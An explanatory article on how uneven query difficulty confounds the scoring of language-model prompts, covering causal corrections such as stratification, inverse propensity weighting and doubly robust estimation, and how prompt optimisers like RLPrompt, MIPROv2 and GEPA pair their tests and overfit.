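# How query difficulty distorts the evaluation of prompts, and when causal corrections help

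## How the choice of test queries can distort the score of a prompt

Prompt evaluation is the practice of measuring how well a large language model, a program that produces text in reply to text, does a task under a given instruction. The text that goes into the model usually has two parts. The query is the particular question or task: one algebra problem, one customer's complaint, one request for a chart. The prompt is the reusable instruction that someone adds to it, for example an order to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, sometimes with a few solved examples. One prompt may accompany many thousands of queries. (The research literature is loose with these words. Papers on routing or on preference data often call the query the "prompt".)

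Two prompts that look equally sensible can give quite different results, which is a reason to compare several. The usual method is to run the model on a set of test queries with each prompt, grade the answers, and use the average grade as the prompt's score.

People first wrote and compared prompts by hand, and many still do. *Automatic Prompt Optimization via Heuristic Search* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this intuition-led work with automatic prompt optimization, in which a program writes and compares the prompts. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical loop. The researchers ran a starting prompt on a set of training queries and collected the ones the model got wrong. They gave the prompt and these failures to a language model, which wrote revised versions. They scored the versions on a separate validation set,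 kept the best, and repeated the process for at most three rounds. Finally, they tested the best prompt on queries that had not been used in the search.

Scoring takes the most compute, because the model must run on every query with every candidate prompt. Picking the best prompt for each query separately takes even more. Some systems therefore use a learned reward model, a second model that needs less compute and is trained on past results to predict how a prompt will score on a query without running the language model. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models*, object that past results mix the quality of a prompt with the kind of queries it was tested on. A prompt tested mostly on easy queries looks better than it is, and a reward model trained on those results may keep predicting high scores for it.

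### A log of two prompts

Suppose a company has used two prompts, A and B, on 100 queries each. The model solves 90% of easy queries and 50% of hard ones with prompt A, and 85% and 40% with prompt B, so A is better for both kinds. However, the staff usually use A for queries that look difficult, so they have used A on 20 easy queries and 80 hard ones, and B on 80 easy queries and 20 hard ones.

| Solved queries | Prompt A | Prompt B |
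|---|---|---|
| Easy | 18 of 20 (90%) | 68 of 80 (85%) |
| Hard | 40 of 80 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| All | 58 of 100 (58%) | 76 of 100 (76%) |

B leads by 18 points on the raw scores. Every entry in the table is correct, but the bottom row is useless for choosing a prompt. If the staff had used A on B's 100 queries, the model would have solved 72 of the 80 easy ones and 10 of the 20 hard ones, for a score of 82 against B's 76.

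A real example of this comes from kidney stone treatment. Open surgery succeeded more often than closed procedures both for small stones (93% vs. 87%) and for large ones (73% vs. 69%). Yet across all patients, closed procedures succeeded more often (83% vs. 78%), because doctors had used open surgery mostly on patients with large stones. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. Bonovas and Piovani (2023), in *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research*, write that it requires both an overlooked variable that influences the result and an uneven distribution of that variable between the groups.

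On an even mix of easy and hard queries, prompt A in the log would score 70%. Only 20% of its queries were easy, 30 points below an even share, and A scores 40 points higher on easy queries than on hard ones, so its raw score is 0.3 × 40 = 12 points too low. For B, 80% of the queries were easy, and it scores 45 points higher on those, so its raw score is 0.3 × 45 = 13.5 points above its even-mix score of 62.5%. The distortion would have been zero if both prompts had received an even mix, or if each had scored the same on easy and hard queries.

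### Potential outcomes and confounding

Statisticians use potential outcomes to state exactly what the raw scores get wrong. Let x be a query, or its measured features, and let the potential outcome Y(t) be the score the query would receive if the model answered it under prompt t. Each query has one potential outcome for every prompt being compared, but the log contains only the score under the prompt the staff used.

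The prompt effect is the expected difference between two potential outcomes of the same query:

τ(x, t) = E[Y(t) − Y(t0) | x],

where t0 is a baseline prompt. The expectation is there because a language model can answer the same query differently on different runs, and because x may describe a whole group of similar queries. With B as the baseline, the effect of A is 5 points on easy queries and 10 points on hard ones.

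Any estimate of the effect of using one prompt instead of another is an average over some population of queries, and it depends on which population is chosen. Prompt A is 7.5 points better than B over all 200 queries in the log, 9 points better over the queries sent to A, and 6 points better over those sent to B. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (Goetghebeur, le Cessie and colleagues, 2020), a tutorial for medical statisticians, puts the choice of population among the first steps of any analysis, before the choice of method. That order makes sense for prompts too, since a company that wants one prompt for all its traffic needs the average over all of it.

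A's raw score estimates E[Y | T = A], the mean score among queries that received A, where T is the prompt that a query received. The company wants E[Y(A)], the mean score if every query received A. The two are equal when the choice of prompt was unrelated to how the queries would have scored. Confounding is the gap that arises between them when another variable, called a confounder, influences both the choice of prompt and the score, as difficulty does in the log.

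This kind of confounding can plausibly arise in several ways. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, give the example of a router, a program that decides which of several models answers each query. If the router sends harder queries to a larger model, that model looks worse than it is. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) note that the difficulty of a software project may affect both which coding assistant a developer calls and whether the resulting patch works. Chen and colleagues add that hard tasks may lead users to try more elaborate prompts, so elaborate prompts could appear to lower scores in a model trained on the record.

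These illustrations do not measure how large the effect is in a working system. There is some direct evidence that assignment in real use is far from random. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026), Claude users choose Opus, the model class the company describes as its most intelligent, for tasks that normally earn higher wages, though wages are only a rough proxy for difficulty.

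### Stratification and inverse propensity weighting

The simplest repair is stratification, which is to compare the prompts only among queries of the same difficulty, then average the results, weighted by the mix of queries one cares about. On easy queries, A scores 90% and B 85%. On hard queries, A scores 50% and B 40%. The log holds 100 queries of each kind, so weighting them equally gives A 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 = 70% and B 0.5 × 85 + 0.5 × 40 = 62.5%. The raw scores were misleading because each prompt's results were weighted by its own mix of easy and hard queries.

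*Causal Confirmation Measures* applies the same step to the kidney stones, replacing each treatment's own mix of stone sizes with the mix among all patients. Open surgery then has the higher success rate, at about 83% against 78%.

Two strata are enough for an invented log, but real queries differ in topic, length, language and much else, and splitting the data by all of these at once would leave most cells empty. Analysts usually use regression instead. They fit a model that predicts the score under each prompt from the query's features, apply it to every query in the log, including those that were run with the other prompt, and average the predictions for each prompt. This follows the same idea as stratification but replaces the cell averages with a fitted curve, so its accuracy depends on how well the curve fits.

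Inverse propensity weighting corrects the comparison without modelling the scores. It uses the propensity, which is the probability that a given query received a given prompt. In the log, the propensity for A was 0.2 for an easy query, since A received 20 of the 100 easy queries, and 0.8 for a hard one. The method weights each result by one over its propensity. An easy query under A counts 1/0.2 = 5 times, representing itself and four similar queries that went to B, and a hard query under A counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times. A's 18 easy successes become 90 and its 40 hard successes become 50, which is 140 out of 200, or 70%. For B the weights are reversed, so its 68 easy successes become 68 × 1.25 = 85 and its 8 hard successes become 8 × 5 = 40, which is 125 out of 200, or 62.5%.

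The two methods give exactly the same result here because the propensities are the proportions in the table. With many features, they usually differ. Regression needs a good model of how scores depend on the query, while weighting needs a good model of how prompts were assigned. The owners of a deployed system may well know the assignment rule exactly because they wrote it, in which case weighting has the advantage.

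Inverse propensity weighting can produce estimates with high variance. If A had been tested on only one of 100 easy queries, that result would carry a weight of 100 and determine half of A's score. *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches* (Zhang, Lüdtke and Robitzsch, 2026) describes two common remedies. One is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records, which introduces a slight bias but usually makes the estimate much more stable. The other is truncation, which raises any propensity below a chosen floor to that floor. A floor of 0.05, for example, keeps every weight at or below 20. Truncation also introduces bias, which remains however large the log grows.

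### The doubly robust estimator

A doubly robust estimator uses both models. It begins with the predicted score of every query under prompt t, as regression does. It then looks at the queries that really received t, takes the errors of the predictions there, weights the errors by one over the propensity, and adds the average back as a correction. In symbols, for n queries,

V(t) = (1/n) Σᵢ { m(xᵢ, t) + I(Tᵢ = t) · [Yᵢ − m(xᵢ, t)] / e(t | xᵢ) },

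where m(xᵢ, t) is the predicted score of query i under prompt t, e(t | xᵢ) is its estimated propensity, and I(Tᵢ = t) equals 1 if the query received t and 0 otherwise.

One accurate model can compensate for a poor one, as the log shows. Suppose the score model predicts A's raw average, 58%, for every query regardless of difficulty, while the propensities are right. A succeeded on 18 of its 20 easy queries, against a predicted 11.6, and the weight of 5 turns this excess of 6.4 into 32. It succeeded on 40 of its 80 hard queries, against a predicted 46.4, and the weight of 1.25 turns this shortfall of 6.4 into −8. The correction is 24 over 200 queries, or 12 points, which raises A's estimate from 58% to 70%. The same calculation for B subtracts 13.5 points from 76%, giving 62.5%.

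If the propensities are wrong, say 0.5 for every query, but the score model is right, the estimates are again 70% and 62.5%. The model's predictions match the successes in each group exactly, so the errors sum to zero and the wrong weights have no effect.

With both models wrong in these ways, the excess of 6.4 and the shortfall of 6.4 receive the same weight and cancel, so the estimator returns the raw scores of 58% and 76%. Zhang and colleagues show that the bias depends on the product of the two models' errors, so it is small if either error is small and can be large if neither is. They quote a textbook warning that the estimator is in that case "possibly doubly fragile". In their simulations, a closely related estimator, which uses the inverse propensities as weights when fitting the score regression, gave the best protection among the methods they compared.

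The name "doubly robust" can also mislead readers about error bars. *Choosing Covariate Balancing Methods for Causal Inference* explains that double robustness is a property of the estimate, which converges to the correct value as data accumulate if either model is correct. This property does not by itself guarantee a valid confidence interval.

### What the corrections assume

All these methods rest on conditions that no one can verify from the log alone. The most demanding is that the measured variables x include everything that influenced both the choice of prompt and the score. Formally, among queries with the same x, the potential outcomes are independent of the prompt that the query received. In the example, the label "easy" or "hard" must capture everything that the staff reacted to. If they also noticed that some hard queries were hopeless and gave those to A, stratifying by the label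 would still leave A at a disadvantage.

Logs seldom include such a label, so someone has to construct it. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) offers one practical measure, the mean reward-model score of ten sampled answers to each query. A low mean marks a hard query. This is reasonable, but ten runs per query would be more than enough to run both A and B on every query, which would leave no confounding to remove. Measures that need less compute, such as a guess from the query's text, contain error, and adjusting for a faulty measure of difficulty removes only part of the bias.

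Some confounders do not appear in the query, so no analysis of its text can reveal them. Jin and Syrgkanis give the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it and then rates the result kindly. They propose a small randomised experiment in which chance overrides the user's choice, so that taste no longer affects which model is used. They prove that this experiment, combined with the ability to rerun the models on stored inputs, is enough to recover what each model would achieve, under assumptions that include single-round use without memory. The large log, the biggest of the three data sources, then serves only to make the estimates more precise, because adding more records of biased choices does not remove the bias.

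A separate condition is overlap, also called positivity, which means that every kind of query must have had a real chance of receiving every prompt under comparison. If the staff had sent no easy queries to A, the cell for A on easy queries would be empty and the propensity would be zero, so the weight would be undefined because it divides by the propensity. Regression would still give an estimate, but it would be extrapolated from hard queries. A router that follows a fixed rule violates overlap completely, even when the rule is known. Frauen and colleagues see weak overlap as an open problem for prompts in particular, since a log typically contains many prompts and most have appeared with only a narrow range of queries.

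Finally, the notation Y(t) assumes that each query has a single well-defined score under each prompt. This requires that one run not affect another. An assistant that keeps notes between sessions could violate this, since a good answer under prompt A on Monday might help it give a good answer under prompt B on Tuesday. Each label in the log must also refer to the same prompt and model throughout. If somebody rewrote prompt B in March, or the supplier replaced the model behind it, the estimate for B averages over a mixture of versions that nobody can now deploy.

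### Confounding, luck, noise and a changed mix

Query difficulty can interfere with comparisons between prompts in four ways. Discussions of "difficulty bias" often conflate them, although they require different remedies.

Confounding is systematic, meaning that something about the query influenced which prompt it was given. Collecting more data does not remove it. If the log above were a thousand times larger but prompts were assigned in the same way, B would still lead by 18 points, with much narrower error bars. Confounding can be addressed by adjusting for difficulty or by assigning prompts at random.

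Chance imbalance arises when queries are assigned at random but the sample is small. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares it to two students who take different years' exams. If one scores 50% on this year's exam and the other scores 60% on last year's, last year's questions may just have been easier. Suppose a coin flip decides which of the two prompts gets each query, and each prompt gets about 20. The true gap is 7.5 points, but the measured gap has a standard error of about 15 points, so B, the worse prompt, will often score higher. With 2,000 queries each, the standard error falls to 1.5 points, and the better prompt will almost certainly score higher.

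Automatic selection increases the risk of mistaking luck for quality, because the best score among many candidates is partly due to luck. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and tested all six pairs without correcting for the number of tests. At least one pair seemed to differ in 19% of 2,000 repetitions, against the intended 5%. A stricter significance threshold helps with this problem, as does testing the winner on fresh queries, but causal adjustments do not.

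Difficulty also acts as noise in a fully crossed test, one that runs every prompt on every query. Mandujano Reyes writes the score of model m on question i as

s = μ + αₘ + δᵢ + γᵢₘ,

that is, an overall mean, an effect of the model, an effect of the question that all models share, and a remainder. Subtract one model's score from another's on the same question and δᵢ disappears. The algebra is the same with prompts in place of models. Difficulty can be as large and as varied as it likes and cannot favour anyone, because everyone met the same queries. Nor does this depend on the tidy additive form. In the two-prompt example the advantage of A differs between easy and hard queries, and running both prompts on all 200 would still give 70% and 62.5% on average.

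In a fully crossed test, variation in query difficulty makes differences in performance harder to detect if the analyst ignores the pairing. Mandujano Reyes scored six small open models on the same 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The models' averages ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. With these same averages, an analysis that ignored which question each score belonged to found moderate evidence of some difference among the models (p = 0.013), while one that accounted for the questions found much stronger evidence (p = 0.0005).

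Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the gain from pairing "free" because it requires no extra runs and appears whenever two models tend to get the same questions wrong. Wang gives figures for HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. Without pairing, two typical models must differ by about 11 points before the difference is statistically significant. Pairing lowers this to 8 points. Also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4, because much of the remaining noise comes from the model answering the same question differently each time.

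The last of the four is a change in the mix of queries after the test. Under another prompt, C, the model solves 95% of easy queries and 30% of hard ones. A fully crossed test on an even mix gives C 62.5% and A 70%, so the company rightly picks A. Then the traffic shifts until nine queries in ten are easy, and C would now score 88.5% and A 86%. The test was fair and its result was correct for the queries in it, but those queries no longer represent the traffic.

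Jin and Syrgkanis treat this problem separately from confounding, with a separate assumption that the queries in the experiment come from the same population as the queries to be averaged over. If that assumption fails, their method still gives the value for each kind of query the experiment covered, but the overall averages no longer apply. Someone who has kept separate scores for each kind of query can reweight them to the new mix, much as in stratification, provided the test included enough queries of every kind.

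### Terms that depend on the query alone

A system that picks a prompt for each query needs only the order of the prompts for that one query, the within-query ranking. This makes it immune to a large class of errors. Suppose a predictor gives query x under prompt t the score f(x, t), and someone adds to it any function h(x) of the query alone. For two prompts t and t′,

[f(x, t) + h(x)] − [f(x, t′) + h(x)] = f(x, t) − f(x, t′).

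A term added equally to every prompt's score on a query cancels when the prompts are compared, so their order doesn't change. For example, a predictor that overestimates scores on every geometry problem by 30 points under every prompt will still choose the right prompt for each problem.

In the special case Chen and colleagues use, the prompt effect τ(x, t) is the expected score under prompt t minus the expected score under the baseline. The baseline's score depends only on the query, so the prompt with the largest effect for a given query also has the highest expected score. They note that estimating either quantity leads to the same choice.

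Accuracy in predicting scores is therefore a poor guide to a predictor's usefulness in choosing prompts. In the example, a predictor could give 87.5% to every easy query and 45% to every hard one, whether the prompt is A or B. It would capture most of the predictable variation in scores but wouldn't help in choosing between A and B.

The result also narrows the criticism of learned reward models. Query difficulty can make a predictor misrank prompts only if it distorts the part of the prediction that varies with the prompt. It is not enough that queries differ in difficulty, or that the predictor has learned their difficulty. A purely correlational predictor can still get prompt effects right. If x includes everything that drove the assignment, and there is overlap, then the average score among queries with features x that received t equals the mean potential outcome E[Y(t) | x], so an ordinary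 predictor that gets this average right also gets the prompt effect right.

One way query difficulty can affect a prompt's predicted score is through a missing difficulty feature. In the log, 50% of all queries are easy, but 80% of those that received prompt B are easy. A predictor with no other information about difficulty will associate B with easy queries and rate B higher for every query, including the hard ones.

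Difficulty can also leak into the estimated effect of the prompt when it is recorded and included in the model. Many fitting methods shrink their coefficients to avoid fitting noise. Ridge regression does this by penalizing large coefficients. When it is fitted to the 200 records with difficulty and prompt as the two inputs, each coded as plus or minus one, a light penalty correctly ranks A above B. If the penalty weight is raised above about 53, B ranks higher, because the shrunken coefficient for difficulty leaves part of the difference between easy and hard queries unexplained, and the model attributes that part to the prompt. Double machine learning can limit this leakage by first subtracting from both the score and the prompt's features whatever the query predicts.

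h(x) cancels only when A and B are scored on the same query. If we average a predictor's scores for A over the queries paired with A, and its scores for B over the queries paired with B, h(x) no longer cancels, because the two averages cover different queries.

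## RLPrompt, DSPy and GEPA: optimisers that run their own tests

A prompt optimiser scores the prompts it writes by running the language model, so it controls which prompt is tested on which query. As long as that pairing doesn't depend on difficulty, the confounding in the company's log cannot arise. The scores are still noisy, and some optimisers produce much noisier scores than others.

### Normalising scores query by query

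Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem early, in *RLPROMPT*. Their optimiser, RLPrompt, trains a small neural network to write prompts one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Through reinforcement learning, the network receives a numerical reward for each prompt and learns to write prompts that earn more. In one task, the prompts had to make a language model turn negative reviews into positive ones while keeping their content. The model earns high rewards more easily on sentences that need only a few changed words than on complex ones. Deng and colleagues warned that training on raw rewards could therefore be biased and unstable.

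Their remedy was to try a batch of prompts on each input and judge every prompt against the others in the batch. If R(x, t) is the reward for prompt t on query x, the normalised reward is

z(x, t) = [R(x, t) − mean R(x, t′)] / st. dev. R(x, t′),

where the mean and standard deviation run over all the prompts t′ tried on x.

Suppose the rewards for three prompts are 90, 88 and 86 on an easy sentence and 60, 45 and 30 on a hard one. The lowest raw reward on the easy sentence is 26 points above the highest on the hard one. Subtracting each sentence's mean (88 and 45) and dividing by its standard deviation (1.6 and 12.2) gives normalised rewards of 1.22, 0 and −1.22 for both sentences.

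Subtracting the mean removes any term that depends on the query alone. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives every query the same spread, so a 2-point lead on the easy sentence counts as much as a 15-point lead on the hard one. This is harmless for a system that picks a prompt for each query, since the order of the prompts within a query stays the same, but it can change which prompt is chosen when a single prompt is used for all queries. With only two prompts, the normalised rewards are always +1 and −1 unless they tie, however small the gap, so averaging them amounts to counting wins. If A beats B by 1 point on two queries and loses by 30 on a third, B has the higher average reward by more than 9 points, but A has the higher average normalised reward. RLPrompt is less affected because its network receives the input when it writes the prompt, and so can learn to favour different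 prompts for different inputs.

If all the prompts succeed or all fail, and the score is either right or wrong, the standard deviation is zero and the formula gives zero divided by zero. Programmers usually add a small constant to the denominator, which sets every normalised reward to zero, so the network learns nothing from the query. That is reasonable, since the query gave no evidence about which prompt is better, but the runs still used compute. Near-unanimous results cause more trouble. When seven of eight prompts succeed, the one failure gets −2.65 and each success gets 0.38, whereas in a four-to-four split each failure gets −1 and each success gets 1. A prompt therefore gets the heaviest penalty when it fails where almost all others succeed, even if the failure was one unlucky run.

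Deng and colleagues tested the normalisation by training with and without it on Yelp reviews, using the small language model distilGPT-2 and five random seeds for each version. The normalised version reached higher rewards and improved more steadily. Without normalisation, training easily collapsed under the original settings, so they rescaled the rewards from a range of 50 to 100 to a range of −50 to 50, which helped considerably. That rescaling was the same for all queries, so the normalised version's remaining advantage presumably came from treating each query separately. The experiment did not separate the effect of subtracting the mean from that of dividing by the standard deviation.

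Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *RPS*, built a system that chooses questioning strategies for a simulated lawyer whose client holds back facts. They rebuilt RLPrompt to compare it with their own method and kept its normalisation, again because some cases are harder than others. In their own method, the reward is the share of the remaining distance to the full facts that the lawyer closes in one round. This puts early and late rounds on a common scale, but it does not compare strategies on the same case, so a reticent client can lower the reward whichever strategy the system picks.

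### How much precision pairing adds

Normalisation relies on several prompts having met the same query, and this also makes a plain comparison of averages more precise. Let S(A) and S(B) be the scores of two prompts on a query drawn at random. If each prompt runs on its own n queries, the difference between their average scores has variance

[Var S(A) + Var S(B)] / n.

If both run on the same n queries, the variance is

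[Var S(A) + Var S(B) − 2 Cov(S(A), S(B))] / n.

The covariance measures how much the two scores rise and fall together from query to query. Shared difficulty makes it positive, which reduces the variance of the difference by twice the covariance. If A tended to solve the queries that B failed, the covariance would be negative and pairing would make the comparison less precise.

On an even mix of easy and hard queries, the two prompts in the company's log have variances of 0.210 and 0.234. Difficulty moves A's success rate 20 points to either side of its mean and B's 22.5 points, so the covariance is 0.2 × 0.225 = 0.045. Pairing lowers the variance of the difference from 0.444 to 0.354, or by a fifth. With 25 queries, the standard error of the difference falls from 13.3 to 11.9 points. The gain is modest because the example has only two levels of difficulty, and most of the variation lies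 within each level.

The difficulty of real queries can be much more consistent across prompts. In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built pipelines in which one model call passes its answer to another. They wrote ten prompts for each call and ran all 100 combinations on the same 30 questions. With Claude Haiku 4.5, differences between questions accounted for 91% of the variance in scores on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and 19% on MBPP, a set of programming tasks. The choice of prompt for either call always accounted for less than 1%.

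Given these shares, an unpaired test on HotpotQA would need about eleven times as many queries per prompt to be as precise as a paired one, and about 1.2 times as many on MBPP.

### How MIPROv2 and GEPA choose their queries

DSPy is a framework for writing programs that make one or more language-model calls, and developers can leave the wording of the prompts to an optimiser. One of its optimisers, MIPROv2, is based on MIPRO, a method that Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues describe in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (2024). The optimiser first prepares a set of instructions and solved examples for each call in the program. It then uses a statistical model to choose a combination of these, scores the combination on a random minibatch of training queries, and updates the statistical model with the score before choosing the next one. At regular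 intervals, it runs the combinations with the highest average scores so far on the full training set. At the end, it returns the best of the fully tested combinations.

Past scores influence which combination is tested next, but not which queries it is tested on. Every query is equally likely to be in that test, so there is no confounding to remove. However, each combination is tested on its own minibatch, and some minibatches have more easy queries than others. The statistical model compares the scores as if the minibatches were equally difficult. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues accept this noise for the sake of speed. On two of their tasks, they ran about 300 minibatch trials on a budget that would have allowed 50 full evaluations.

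The full test at the end compares the finalists fairly because they all run on the same queries. But a good combination may never reach that test if it was first scored on a hard minibatch.

GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced, pairs its tests from the start. It divides the training data into a feedback set and a validation set, and repeats the following steps until its budget runs out:

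1. It picks an existing prompt as the parent and runs it on a minibatch drawn at random from the feedback set.
2. It gives a language model the parent prompt, a record of these runs and comments on what went wrong, and the model writes a revised prompt.
3. It runs the revised prompt on the same minibatch and discards it unless the average score has improved.
4. It runs each surviving prompt on the whole validation set.

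Finally, the optimiser returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation set. Step 3 tests parent and child on the same queries, and step 4 tests all the survivors on the same queries, which is a fully crossed test.

Step 3 still favours the child somewhat. The language model wrote the revision after reading about the parent's mistakes on those same queries, so the revision may contain advice that helps with them and little else. One prompt that GEPA produced for HotpotQA includes an example about the population of the Madeira archipelago, which looks like it came from a single training question. Step 4 guards against such advice because the validation queries were not used to write the revision.

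GEPA also compares prompts within each query when choosing parents. For each validation query, it records which prompts share the top score. It drops any prompt that another one dominates across the queries, then picks a parent at random, with probability proportional to the number of queries on which each remaining prompt has the top score. An easy query that every prompt solves therefore gives none of them an advantage. If only one prompt solves a hard query, it remains a candidate even if its average score is poor. This preserves useful ideas, but sometimes also keeps a prompt that solved the query by luck.

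### Easy batches and lucky winners

A minibatch can mislead an optimiser because its mix of easy and hard queries varies by chance. Suppose the optimiser draws 25 queries from an even mix of easy and hard ones, and a prompt scores 40 points higher on the easy ones, as A does in the company's log. The share of easy queries in a batch has a standard deviation of √(0.25/25) = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. This variation alone moves the prompt's score with a standard deviation of 0.1 × 40 = 4 points. Chance variation in the results on individual queries raises the total standard deviation of A's score to about 9 points.

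An optimiser that keeps the highest of many such scores will tend to keep one that was high partly by luck. If twenty prompts are all exactly as good as A, with a true score of 70% on an even mix of queries, and each is tested on its own batch of 25, the highest measured score will average about 86%. If the mix of queries were the only source of variation, the highest would still average about 77%.

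Testing all twenty prompts on the same batch keeps differences in batch difficulty out of the comparison, since an easy batch raises every score alike. In this example, it would barely reduce the inflation, because most of the random variation comes from individual runs. It would help far more on a task like HotpotQA, where most of the variation comes from the questions.

StablePrompt, a later relative of RLPrompt, directly compares scores from different batches of training queries. It scores new prompts on the current batch and adds them to a running list of the best prompts found so far. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, sets out this procedure step by step, and no step retests the listed prompts on a common batch. A prompt scored on an easy batch can therefore stay on the list ahead of better prompts scored on harder ones. This distortion resembles the one in the company's log, but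 larger batches would shrink it because the queries are assigned at random.

### Whether optimised prompts hold up on new queries

Because the winning score is partly luck, the useful measure is the winner's gain over the original prompt on queries the optimiser has not used. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues report scores on both training and test queries, averaged over five runs. On ScoNe, a set of logic puzzles with nested negations, MIPRO scored 74.6% on the training queries and 79.4% on the test queries, which were easier. The unoptimised program scored 57.0% and 69.1%, so the gain shrank from 17.6 points in training to 10.3 in testing. On HoVer, a task of finding evidence for claims, the gain hardly shrank, from 14.5 points to 13.7. Both tasks had 500 training queries.

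Results were much worse with 20 training questions. The second half of the coin-flip study compared six optimisation methods on four tasks, with three repeats of each. Every method tried about 100 candidate prompts, and Zhang and colleagues tested the winning prompts on 100 held-out questions. On Claude Haiku 4.5, 49% of the 72 runs scored lower than the model did without an optimised prompt, which explains the coin flip in the paper's title.

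The successes were not spread evenly across tasks, so the coin-flip comparison is slightly misleading. On HelpSteer2, all six methods beat the unoptimised result, and the best raised it from 68.0 to 74.8. That task requires a graded assessment in a structured data format, which the model can produce but doesn't by default, so a large improvement was easy to find. On the other three tasks, the method averages beat the unoptimised result in only 5 of 18 cases, and the largest gain was 1.1 points. The pattern also depended on the model, since only one of the six methods beat the unoptimised result on HelpSteer2 with Amazon Nova Lite.

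Zhang and colleagues blame the noise in choosing prompts by their scores on 20 questions, and overfitting by the methods that revise their prompts repeatedly. Those methods scored up to 5.6 points higher on the training questions than on the test questions, whereas APE, which writes candidates and ranks them without revising them, showed no such gap. The noise explanation is plausible because, when prompts really differ by a point or less, a test of 20 questions cannot reliably identify the best of 100, and the top scorer may have been lucky.

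They advise writing 10 to 20 prompts, comparing the best with the unoptimised result on 20 held-out questions, and optimising further only if it gains more than 2 points. This rule separated the one successful task from the three failures in their data, but the same luck can affect its result. On a task marked right or wrong, one question out of 20 is worth 5 points, and the best of 20 equally good prompts will usually clear a 2-point threshold.

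Chen's audit gives more support for optimising prompts, but less for using elaborate optimisers. Its control method repeatedly shows a language model a few random examples of the task, asks it for a prompt and scores that prompt on a validation sample, then keeps the best one. It doesn't give the model feedback on mistakes or revise the prompts. Across six tasks with GPT-4.1-mini, the unoptimised prompts averaged 50.2% on the test queries, while the control method and GEPA both averaged 61.1%. The control method needed 55% fewer runs than GEPA.

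Despite the tie, results differed between tasks. GEPA led by 6 points on HotpotQA and by nearly 5 on LiveBench-Math, a set of maths problems, while the control method led on three other tasks. These were mostly single runs, so they do not establish a firm ranking, but they show that optimised prompts can beat the original ones by a wide margin on new queries when the original leaves plenty of room for improvement.

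The validation scores did not predict the size of that improvement well. For four winning prompts from the control method, Chen compares the validation score that led to each prompt's selection with its score on the test queries.

| Task and model | Validation | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench, GPT-4.1-mini | 96.7% | 51.5% | 45.2 points |
| IFBench, Qwen3-8B | 88.3% | 43.9% | 44.4 points |
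| AIME-2025, GPT-4.1-mini | 80.0% | 48.0% | 32.0 points |
| AIME-2025, Qwen3-8B | 66.7% | 55.3% | 11.4 points |

Chen attributes the gaps to a "winner's-curse effect", meaning that the winner of a noisy contest tends to have an inflated score. This is plausible for AIME-2025, a mathematics competition. The budget there is consistent with testing twenty candidates on 15 queries each, and luck alone could inflate the score of the best of twenty equally good prompts by about 24 points. The effect is too small to explain the 45-point gap on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. The budget there suggests twenty candidates tested on 30 queries each, which would inflate the best score by about 17 points. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from validation queries that were easier than the test queries, and a larger sample of the same validation queries would not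 fix that.

A comparison on AIME-2025 with Qwen3-8B supports the same conclusion. When the control method used the first 15 of the 45 validation problems, the winning prompt scored 73.3% on them and 46.0% on the test. With a random 15, the winner scored 66.7% and 55.3%, and with all 45, 55.6% and 53.3%. Every candidate within a run was tested on the same problems, so an easy subset could not favour one of them directly, but it could still reward prompts that suit easy problems. These are single runs, so part of the 9-point test difference between the first 15 and the random 15 may be luck.

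Searching longer had mixed results. On LiveBench-Math, tripling the number of runs raised the validation score but lowered the test score. On HoVer, a budget comparable to GEPA's raised the test score with GPT-4.1-mini from 45.7% to 54.7%, and the validation and test scores stayed within about 3 points of each other. Testing more candidates makes the search more likely to find a good prompt, but also more likely to pick one that scored well by chance. Which effect is larger depends on how much the candidates really differ.

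### What optimiser logs reveal about edits

Optimisers leave detailed records, which can be searched for edits that tend to help. In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (May 2026) searched logs from DSPy, GEPA and TextGrad, an optimiser that revises prompts in response to written criticism. Their unit of analysis is a pair of consecutive prompts, before and after an edit, and the outcome is the change in accuracy on a fixed evaluation set. The main analysis covers 2,095 pairs from DSPy. They used another 17,708 pairs from TextGrad and GEPA only to check whether some of the patterns pointed in the same direction.

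Both prompts in a pair were tested on the same fixed set of queries, so query difficulty could not favour either. The confounder here is how well the earlier prompt performed. An optimiser may add a warning such as "make sure to" because the earlier prompt was doing badly, so edits that add warnings may start from weaker prompts than other edits.

Gong and Wen used inverse propensity weighting to adjust for this. They had GPT-4o, a language model, rate every prompt on twelve features, such as clarity and the amount of irrelevant information. For each feature, they estimated the probability that an edit would increase it, given the earlier prompt's length, its number of solved examples, its room for improvement, the model, the dataset and the stage of the search. They capped the weights at 10.

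The weighting changed the estimates by 0.018 on average, or 1.8 points of accuracy. Reweighting a finite sample shifts the estimates a little even when there is no bias to remove, so the change is some evidence that the unweighted figures were biased, but not the confirmation that Gong and Wen take it to be.

They ran 60 main tests, one for each feature in each of five groups of tasks. Eleven were significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about three, and two remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Edits that added irrelevant information were associated with a 6.0-point fall on sequential reasoning, and edits that told the model to monitor its own reasoning were associated with a 6.2-point rise. Both results come from a single dataset. In a separate set of 15 tests on inserted phrases, two more results survived correction. The larger was a 10.3-point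 fall in mathematics after general instructions such as "make sure to", and most of that fall came from one of the two mathematics datasets.

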